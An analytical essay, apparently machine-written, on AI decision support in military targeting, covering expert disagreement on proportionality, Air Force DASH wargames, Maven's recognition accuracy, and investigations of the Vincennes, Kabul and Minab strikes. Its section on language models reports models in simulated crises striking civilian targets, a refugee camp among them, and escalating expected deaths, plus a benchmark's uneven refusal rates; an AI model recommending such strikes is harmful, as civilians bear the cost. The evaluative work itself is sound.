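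The law allows some disagreement about proportionality. It forbids excessive harm, and two reasonable commanders may draw the line in different places, just as two fair judges may give different sentences. But if one commander would accept five civilian deaths for a target and another would accept fifty, then the choice of commander on duty determines whether killing a family of eight next door counts as acceptable. The law can clearly forbid fewer attacks when it allows a wider range of answers.

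Written scenarios probably exaggerate some disagreements and hide others. Real commanders can discuss a strike with lawyers and colleagues, and casualty thresholds influence what they regard as normal. Both should bring their judgements closer together. But real staff also disagree about the facts. One analyst may think a house is empty while another thinks six people live there, and neither knows exactly what destroying the target will achieve. Surveys that supply these facts leave out much of the difficulty. They also cannot show whether an officer who sets a low limit on civilian deaths at a desk would keep to it after losing soldiers that morning.

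### What officers want from AI

Surveys of officers' trust in AI mostly cover which systems they would accept, not which strikes they would approve. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions, which are made well above the level of a single strike. In this conjoint experiment, officers judged imaginary systems with different combinations of features, so that the researcher could work out which features mattered. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

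In related work on human-machine teams, Lushenko surveyed senior officers because troops won't necessarily trust the AI their forces buy (*Trust but Verify*, Modern War Institute). He found that trust varied with the level of decision and the type of human oversight, and that officers could support adopting a technology they didn't trust.

That gap between support and trust is a reason to interpret opinion surveys cautiously, and the West Point study gives another. Cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from zero to one, but cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. A person's score also did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. An army that wants to know whether its officers rely too much on software should give them faulty outputs in exercises and count how many they catch.

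### A machine without an answer key

A developer can train software to recognise rocket launchers because each training picture either shows a launcher or doesn't, even if people label some pictures wrongly. For proportionality, the developer has only people's judgements to train on, and Statman and colleagues found that experts' judgements differ too much to provide a single standard for the software to learn.

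Averaging experts' answers doesn't resolve their disagreement. If three experts would accept at most 2, 5 and 50 deaths for the same target, the average is 19, which two of them would consider far too high and the third needlessly strict. The median, 5, is less sensitive to the extreme answer, but choosing it is a policy decision that can't be settled with data.

Disagreement between experts also makes software hard to test. Suppose two experts judge 100 possible strikes and disagree about 40 of them. Software that copies the first expert perfectly will score 100% if that expert marks the test and 60% if the other does. A developer could advertise either figure. Each expert would also score 60% if the other marked the test, so a low score wouldn't necessarily mean that the software was worse than a human expert.

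Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, makes the more fundamental objection that such systems may reduce the legal judgement to a calculation and displace the reasoning the law expects of a commander. A displayed number could also influence that reasoning without replacing it. Statman and colleagues tested for the influence of an unrelated number because people's estimates tend to drift towards figures they have just seen. A commander would find it hard to ignore a recommended limit of 20, even if it was labelled advisory.

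Some of these objections can be answered well. A commander's decision depends on facts as well as values, and software can provide better information about the facts without determining how many deaths are excessive. Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help to protect civilians. Better information about displaced families around the factory in Hawija could have helped both a strict commander and a permissive one. Developers can also test this kind of output by comparing the number of people the software predicted in a building with the number who were there.

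Software could help with consistency too. If a commander accepted two expected civilian deaths in a strike on a mortar crew on Monday and is about to accept twelve for a similar crew on Thursday, the system could show both cases and prompt the commander for a reason. There may be a good one, such as an imminent attack on a town. If there isn't, the commander may notice that anger or fatigue has changed the decision. The software would need to identify similar cases but not calculate an acceptable number of deaths, though deciding which cases count as similar also takes some judgement.

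Consistency between commanders is dangerous when their shared standard allows too much civilian harm. When commanders set their own limits, some will refuse strikes that others would approve, but if they all follow software whose limit is too high, none of them may refuse, and the same error will recur in every strike. It would therefore be safer for the system to have commanders record their own limit first and then show them the range of limits that experts gave for similar cases than to give them a single recommended number.

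## Military trials and tests of the machines

Laboratory experiments simplify targeting even when soldiers take part. Since 2025, the U.S. Air Force has tested decision-support tools on more realistic problems in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers, mostly from private companies, build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

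DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes how the Air Force runs these trials. Battle managers first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools, which gives the Air Force a baseline. Developers then write software to help the battle managers and revise it after practice runs. Finally, the battle managers fight a similar simulated battle with the new tools. Each of the three trials in 2025 covered a different kind of decision.

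### DASH 1: what to do about an object

In April 2025, U.S. and Canadian battle managers worked with four company teams and a team of Air Force coders. For each object in the simulation, the tools had to identify which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. An action could be an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies.

In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that crews with the tools decided seven times as fast on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

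Crews ran the baseline first, so they had already practised on a similar battle when they got the tools. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if the software and the people had the same error rate, total errors would rise with output. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a crew that goes from 10 proposals to 30 has three bad ones to catch instead of one.

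### DASH 2: which weapon to use

In July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools took less than ten seconds, gave 30 times as many options as human-only teams and were about as accurate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and officials said that correcting one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

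Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the trials, was less enthusiastic. He told Breaking Defense that AI tools had produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the tools' options "weren't necessarily completely viable" (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). As an example, he told The War Zone about software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

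Both accounts of DASH 2 could be true, since the human crews' options may have been just as flawed. The Air Force didn't publish the crews' error rate.

The speed figures are harder to reconcile. By Claude's figures, the software produced a set of options 120 times as fast, or 400 times as fast per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that it was sixteen times as fast (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Claude's figures also leave out the human checking he considers necessary. If a battle manager spent 30 seconds checking each of the ten options, the whole job would take just over five minutes, which is about three times as fast as the human staff.

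Nobody could check every solution the most productive tools generated. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, more than 1,800 of each company's solutions would be unusable. The software ranked its options, so crews would probably look only at the top few. The validity of those few matters most, but the Air Force hasn't published it.

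Breaking Defense reported that the errors were subtle, which makes them harder to catch. The simulation also included Army, Navy, space and cyber systems that many Air Force crews didn't know well. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools made him think of options he would have missed, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The laboratory results suggest that people defer most when they have little evidence of their own, so crews may be least able to check the software's advice about unfamiliar systems, even though that advice seems especially useful to them.

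### DASH 3: whole plans

In the September 2025 trial, people and machines had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, supporting aircraft and timing. Seven teams built tools for U.S., Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that evaluators judged 97% of the best machine's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced. People typically took around 19 minutes.

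Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the conditions favoured the software. The Air Force deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under stress. They had about 20 pages of new material to read, and some forgot or misremembered it. The company with the 97% score had reformatted the data and rewritten the guidance so that its tool could use them. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

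The trial still shows that software can outperform trained people on unfamiliar problems, which commanders also face in war. But it compares the best of several machines with people's typical performance, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores. It also compares a machine alone with people alone. One operator called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point. The published results don't show how good the plans were after crews had worked on them, or whether crews caught the 3% of the best tool's options that were bad.

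Ohlund's statement that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" doesn't contradict Claude's complaint, because Ohlund was talking about DASH 3 and Claude about DASH 2. The War Zone called the faults in DASH 2 "hallucinations", but in Claude's example the software left out a relevant fact rather than inventing one. Henley defines hallucinations broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Some of the rejected options from the best tool could fit that definition, so Ohlund presumably meant something narrower.

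DASH 3 is also weak evidence that developers had fixed the weather problem. An officer told DefenseScoop that tools in earlier trials had made mistakes because the Air Force hadn't given them weather data. In DASH 3 the simulation still couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields instead. Those announcements didn't test whether a tool could identify which weapons have sensors that work through cloud.

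The Air Force wants these tools to succeed, and its own staff supplied nearly all the figures. Officials volunteered some unflattering facts, which makes them more credible, but they haven't published how many options they scored, who judged the options, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who helps run the trials, calls them experiments rather than tests, because "in a test, people go in expecting to pass". Experimenting is a sensible way to develop software, but it can't establish how reliable the software would be in war.

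### Whether anyone scored civilian harm

The published accounts of the three trials include no score for civilian harm. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors a battle manager considers when choosing a weapon, and the recommendations in DASH 1 had to stay within limits such as the rules of engagement. Evaluators may therefore have rejected some options for endangering civilians, but nobody has published how many options they rejected for this reason or how many civilians the accepted options would have put at risk.

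Tactical validity does not measure civilian harm. Ohlund said that the tools in DASH 3 accounted for risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. A plan can do well on all of these and still kill civilians. In the invented case of the truck in a village, a large bomb dropped at once and a small missile fired later on an empty road could both be valid ways to destroy a rocket launcher. An evaluator who cared only about speed and certainty would prefer the bomb.

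DASH 2 also started with an identified target, so it couldn't measure misidentification. A plan to destroy a target can be tactically perfect even if the target was misidentified and is actually a truck full of irrigation pipes.

Validity and civilian safety overlap, since a weapon that loses its target in cloud may hit something else. But the Air Force could measure civilian harm directly. In its trials, crews already fight similar battles with and without the tools, so it could add civilians and misleading objects to both sets of battles and compare the strikes that crews approve.

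### Trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools. One identified and categorised objects, another matched them with weapons or other responses, and the third produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way but decisions were significantly faster.

Linking tools lets errors accumulate. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only 73% of cases. At 97% each, the figure would be 91%. A mistake by the first tool is especially dangerous because the other two may produce a sound plan for attacking the wrong object.

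Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager in the trial, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the tool. The crew used the time saved to handle more taskings rather than to think longer about each one.

The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026 that included tools to recommend actions against targets, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley says in the same account that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Changing the rules partway through would be a good way to test whether software and crews keep to new limits on strikes, but the official account gives no accuracy figures.

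Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) describes an April exercise in which a brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used language models to help analyse the mission and draft orders. Its battalions finished their defensive preparations 72 hours early, which gave them more time to rehearse. But the commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, didn't let the models devise courses of action, because he thought they didn't understand three-dimensional space.

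Bell's judgement doesn't refute the DASH 3 result, because his brigade used language models to plan a ground battle, while the Air Force compared purpose-built tools on other problems. He also gave no error rates, even for the more than 25,000 battlefield reports his brigade processed with AI in ten days.

### How often Maven recognises a target

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which cites the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Nordot's summary of the Bloomberg report describes a narrower test, in which soldiers and software tried to identify tanks and the software did worst in snow.

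The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published newer figures, and Livingstone was still using the old ones in March 2026. The software has probably improved since 2024, but outsiders can't tell by how much. An analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing systematic tools to measure and predict its algorithms' accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on the place. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's early software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began. These figures don't form a trend, because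 the objects and conditions differed.

A recognition rate for tanks is also a poor measure of the danger to civilians, which depends on how often the software labels other vehicles as tanks. Suppose a district contains 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles. Software that finds 60% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks will flag about six tanks and ten civilian vehicles. Raising the detection rate for tanks to 84% would find two or three more tanks, but the software would still flag about ten civilian vehicles.

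A program's estimate of its own accuracy can also be wrong. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well in perfect conditions but failed after a subtle change. The general blamed the training data.

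This is a serious problem for any system that uses the software's confidence to decide what people should check, as in Kaza and colleagues' radar experiment. If only a quarter of the objects rated 90% likely to be hostile really were hostile, three-quarters of those labels would be wrong, and no person would have checked any of them.

### Language models and civilian targets

Researchers outside the military have tested language models on the question that the DASH accounts leave out. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises run with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30 that included diplomacy and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes targeted plainly civilian places, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

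Gemini-2.5 attacked a civilian target in 5 of its 30 runs and averaged 0.90 such strikes per run. GPT-4o did so in about a third of its runs, and LLaMA-3.1 did so in 20 and averaged 3.47 strikes per run. A run allowed up to 252 actions, so a player choosing at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes. The models clearly avoided civilian targets most of the time. But the list plainly identified the refugee camp as one, so even one strike on it is alarming.

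The models also chose deadlier targets as a crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average number of expected deaths per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Tests consisting of a single question would not detect this increase.

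Drinkall warns that the long list of strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. The models also played governments rather than military staff who choose targets, and were told exactly what each target was. The study therefore measures the models' willingness to attack civilians, not the risk of attacking them by mistake.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested newer models on problems closer to a field commander's. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to mark each recommendation. The compliance score is the share of decisions involving a legal constraint in which the model's recommendation was lawful:

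| Model | Compliance score | Scenarios refused | Also served as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | No |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | No |
| Three small models | 31.0% to 38.5% | 0.7% to 1.5% | No |

The three models used as judges were also tested, and they placed first, second and fourth. They may have favoured their own answers, although a majority vote and fixed checklists would limit this. The gap between the large and small models is too wide for such bias to explain.

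Small models matter because troops with poor communications may need software that runs on a laptop. The small models tested took about 27 to 31 seconds to answer on a gaming laptop. Heavy compression cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds, but saving about ten seconds is far from worth the resulting loss of compliance. The compressed models' compliance scores fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and they often approved attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without recognising that the law protected them.

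The more capable models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality. Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations across the nine models, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. The figure for disproportionate force is less reliable, because Statman and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths are excessive. If three other lawyers had written the checklist, more of the recommendations might have passed.

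How often a model refused to answer was a poor indicator of how lawfully it behaved. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but had a lower compliance score on the scenarios it answered. The three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although Li and colleagues considered the violence in the two groups of scenarios comparable.

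Li and colleagues didn't give the same scenarios to officers, so a score of 92% can't show whether a commander would do better without the model. People scored 48% in DASH 3, which is a reason not to assume that a commander would. The benchmark also doesn't show how many of the unlawful recommendations an officer would catch with only a minute to read each one.

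## What investigations of three strikes found

Crews in a trial know the battle is simulated, so trials can't show how people treat a machine's output when lives depend on it. Investigators of real strikes can examine this, though usually only after something has gone wrong. Three American strikes went wrong in different ways. In 1988 a warship's crew shot down an airliner that the ship's computer had correctly recorded as climbing. In 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after staff had watched his car for hours. In 2026 a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, apparently because official records still showed the building as part of a naval base.

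### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the data recordings show the plane climbing steadily on an almost constant course. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

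The crew thought an F-14 fighter was attacking them. Early on, someone in the ship's combat information centre reported that the aircraft was transmitting a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner sent no such code, and the operator's equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Crew members then reported that the plane was descending towards the ship at a fighter's speed. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers, had the correct data, which showed a slow aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

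According to the official inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to fire. He was also directing the gun battle, so he had little chance to check what his crew told him. Fogarty thought that one officer had become convinced the plane was an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted later readings to fit that belief. He called this "scenario fulfillment", which is a form of confirmation bias.

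Aegis made the mistake easier by showing altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times to tell whether a plane was climbing. Rogers heard that the plane was descending, but he didn't hear the readings. Anyone who had compared two readings aloud could have corrected the mistake.

Another American warship, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its crew correctly judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere only seconds before the Vincennes fired. Rogers didn't need their agreement to fire, and he had very little time to ask for it.

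A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. It had come from an airfield that fighters used, it was flying towards a ship in combat, and it hadn't answered radio warnings. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. So Rogers was looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless, and missing information counted against the passengers. The legal presumption of civilian status instead requires evidence that a target is military.

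Human error and machine error are harder to separate than Time's headline summary of the leaked findings, *Blaming men not machines*, suggests. The inquiry led the Navy to modify the displays that show critical information about approaching targets and to introduce psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. If a display leads stressed people to misread correct data, its designers share responsibility for the result.

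### The Kabul drone strike

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans while U.S. forces were evacuating people. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. On 29 August, staff saw a white Corolla near a building they associated with the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Drones followed it for about eight hours.

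The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts, made several stops and loaded the car with containers of water, which analysts appear to have mistaken for explosives. In the late afternoon he drove into the courtyard of his family's home. Staff had only minutes to decide whether to fire. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

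Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and announced his conclusions that November. He blamed errors in carrying it out, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child in the strike area two minutes before launch. He said the child was easy to miss in real time but visible to someone who was looking.

Eight hours of watching didn't expose the mistake. Most of the drone footage was ambiguous, and a biased observer can become more certain with every ambiguous sight, until modest mistakes about each one add up to near certainty. As a made-up example, suppose staff start with a 1% chance that this particular car carries a bomb. They then see five things, such as a stop at a suspicious address or a heavy container, each of which is really twice as likely if the driver is a bomber. If the five are independent,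 the odds should rise from 1:99 to 32:99, or a probability of about 24%. If staff instead treat each one as five times as likely, the odds become 3,125:99, or about 97%.

The long watch also gave staff hours to consider whether the driver was an attacker, but they couldn't know who would be in the courtyard until he arrived. On the second question, the Kabul strike was as hurried as many other dynamic strikes. Someone assigned to argue that the car was harmless might have helped with both questions, and the inspector general recommended a role of this kind.

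The bias seems to have continued after the strike. Officials initially took a second explosion as confirmation of their belief that the car had carried a bomb, but a later review found that a propane tank was a more likely cause.

Published findings do not attribute any part of the mistake to software that recognises or ranks targets. The drones supplied video, and people interpreted it. A program that counted people in the courtyard might have detected the child, but the crew would still have had to receive a warning and decide to act on it within two minutes. The program also would not have corrected the mistaken belief that the driver was a bomber.

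### Minab: a planned target

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven. On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The New York Times (2026), citing officials and others familiar with the inquiry, reported that by 11 March military investigators had made a preliminary finding that an American Tomahawk cruise missile was responsible.

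The school was on lists of targets selected before the opening strikes, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring base explained the damage (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The U.S. State Department rejected their report.

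The Minab strike was deliberate targeting, which is supposed to leave time for careful study, so nobody had to make a split-second decision about whether the building was a school. The strike is relevant to dynamic targeting because staff reportedly dropped checks to save time before a war had begun, even though the target was a building that could not move.

The table shows what people could have known about the site and when. Newspapers and broadcasters worked out its physical history from satellite images, which others can check. The account of what happened inside the military's files comes almost entirely from unnamed officials.

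| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | Satellite images |
| 2015–2016 | A fence and separate entrances divide them | Satellite images |
| By 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
| After 2019 | Staff review the site several times but don't update the database | Unnamed officials |
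| December 2025 | People are playing in the school yard | Satellite images |
| Before the strike | Senior commanders approve targets despite warnings that the records are old | Unnamed officials |

### The note that went nowhere

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times account of the 2019 note. The analyst recorded that the site had changed in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to MIDB, the official target database. At least two intelligence databases had never been connected to MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

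The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* includes a similar account from an unnamed U.S. official. The official said that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed the targets did not know this. The two accounts support each other, although both news organisations could have spoken to the same people.

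The link between two systems failed. The analyst did the difficult part by recognizing that a building on a naval base had become a school. Copying that conclusion into the database should have been easy, but careful analysis could not protect the school if nobody had the job of copying it, or if the analyst assumed that the tool did so automatically.

The later reviews are harder to explain. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), which restates the press reports, says that staff looked at the site "multiple additional times" without updating the database. The published accounts don't establish why. Staff may have been checking something else, such as whether the base was active, or they may have noticed the school and again recorded it in the wrong place.

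The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources described some of the target information as about a decade old. Pictures from before 2015 would have shown nothing unusual, but pictures from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the play area. If planners used the 2019 pictures, old imagery alone can't explain the mistake, and someone must have failed to look at them closely or to compare them with earlier ones.

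More recent imagery existed, but it isn't clear whether the planners had it. A picture taken at any time in December 2025 would have been less than 90 days old on the day of the strike, recent enough to avoid the warning about old imagery in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction on collateral damage.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

CNN reported on 7 July 2026 that the target databases had warned users about the old records. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which CNN published later that month, repeats the main findings. According to the reports, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date and approved the strikes. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that the decision directly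 contributed to the attack on the school.

According to a summary of the CNN story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers for targets. Staff couldn't update every record, so they began with those for mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to U.S. forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war started, many lower-priority records were still out of date, including the one for the school.

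It made sense to update the launchers first, since a launcher can move in an hour and may be about to fire. But keeping the unchecked buildings on the list was a mistake. In Kaza and colleagues' radar task, the default for cases that nobody reached also determined who was at risk. Commanders at the start of the Iran war could have left every low-priority target off the list until someone had checked it. They would have had to wait a day or two to strike some legitimate targets, but by this account those targets posed less of an immediate threat.

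If 500 targets carried warnings and each needed two hours of work, the checks would have taken 1,000 hours, or two ten-hour days for 50 analysts. The real numbers aren't public, and trained analysts may have been scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. But the administration spent weeks planning the war, according to the Schiff letter, so it's hard to argue that checking a fixed building was not feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions and that the attack was not a "blameless mistake".

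An individual officer who clicked past a warning has a reasonable defence. If most records in an old database carry the same warning, the officer can't use it to work out which building has become a school, and people learn to ignore constant alarms. This would not excuse commanders who knew that the whole database was out of date, but it might explain why the warnings had so little effect. A warning that an analyst had recorded a change at this particular site would have been more useful, but it was impossible because the two systems weren't linked.

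Another check, called target vetting, was optional. Staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target before a commander approves the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command, which runs U.S. operations in the region, reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting.

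### What part AI played at Minab

Early reports linked the strike to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the U.S. military was using inside Maven. According to The Decoder, the model suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The school may not have been among them, since planners could have taken it directly from the old database. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target.

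Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who say people caused the error. It adds that staff relying on old information were unlikely to question the site's military status unless they compared recent satellite pictures with earlier ones. This is plausible because the wrong record was apparently years older than the military's use of language models for targeting, so the school could have ended up on the list without an AI inventing anything.

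The software could still have contributed. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that an unreleased Pentagon review cited staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. In November, O'Connor listed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes officials had given the press.

"Over-reliance on AI" could describe two different failures. Staff may have assumed that a target was up to date because Maven displayed it among thousands of others in a polished interface. That would be automation bias, though the staff would have been trusting the old record behind the display. Or leaders may have cut back on analysts, or demanded more targets than the remaining analysts could check, because they expected software to do the analysts' work. In that case, each analyst might have been properly sceptical and still have had no time to check. Until the Pentagon releases the review,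 we can't tell whether the phrase refers to the first failure, the second, or both.

Staff cuts at the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians may have removed a chance to catch the mistake, but they didn't create it. The office shrank from 40 people to nine in 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. But he also said people already knew the list was out of date, and the analyst's note dates from 2019.

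Different software might have saved the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* calls the use of old data preventable and notes that these platforms can flag such data and prompt users to verify it, possibly with newer satellite pictures. A simpler program could have compared each target with public maps and asked a person to look at any that appeared to be a school. Some targeting experts proposed such a check to the Los Angeles Times. The program would have had to block the target until someone answered, because commanders had reportedly already bypassed a warning.

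### How many people died at Minab

The published death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, according to the Associated Press. Cohen cites the same media for 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. The figure of 182 may come from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children. The Xinhua summary gives nearly 200.

In April the local prosecutor lowered the official death toll to 156, according to Airwars (2026). That count consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The Associated Press reports that the group's range goes up to 168.

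The best-supported toll is therefore about 156 to 168. The prosecutor's lower figure is more credible because the prosecutor worked for a government with an interest in publicising the deaths, and state media had already spread the higher number widely. Airwars had independent sources for nearly all the names, but its researchers could not visit the site, and the blast left some remains that nobody could identify.

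### Ignored, absent or out of date

On the Vincennes, the machine gave correct information, but people misread it. At Kabul, no machine was reported to have played a part in judging the target. At Minab, people relied on old data.

| Strike | Time available | What the machine provided | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Under four minutes | Correct altitude and speed | Reported a fast, descending aircraft |
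| Kabul | Eight hours of watching, then minutes to fire | Video without reported AI analysis | Took ordinary errands for preparations for an attack |
| Minab | Weeks of planning | An old record and, reportedly, a warning about its age | Used the record and bypassed the warning |

The Minab strike partly resembles the Vincennes case. If CNN's sources are right, the databases held a wrong description of the building and a correct warning not to rely on it. Another summary of CNN's story, in Harici, describes MARS as backed by artificial intelligence and says that both MARS and the older database indicated that updates were needed. So people may have trusted a machine too much when they accepted its target and too little when they did not act on its warning about that target.

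General advice about whether to trust people or computers is therefore fairly useless. A rule to trust the computer over the crew might have saved Iran Air 655, but it wouldn't have helped at Kabul, and at Minab the computer's record was wrong. Requiring a person to approve every strike would have changed nothing, because people approved all three.

Extra time protects civilians only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the target is not what it seems. The Vincennes crew clearly needed more time. Staff in the Kabul strike had hours to study the car, but they only grew more confident in their mistaken judgment about it. The planners of the Minab strike had far longer and reportedly spent the time on other things.

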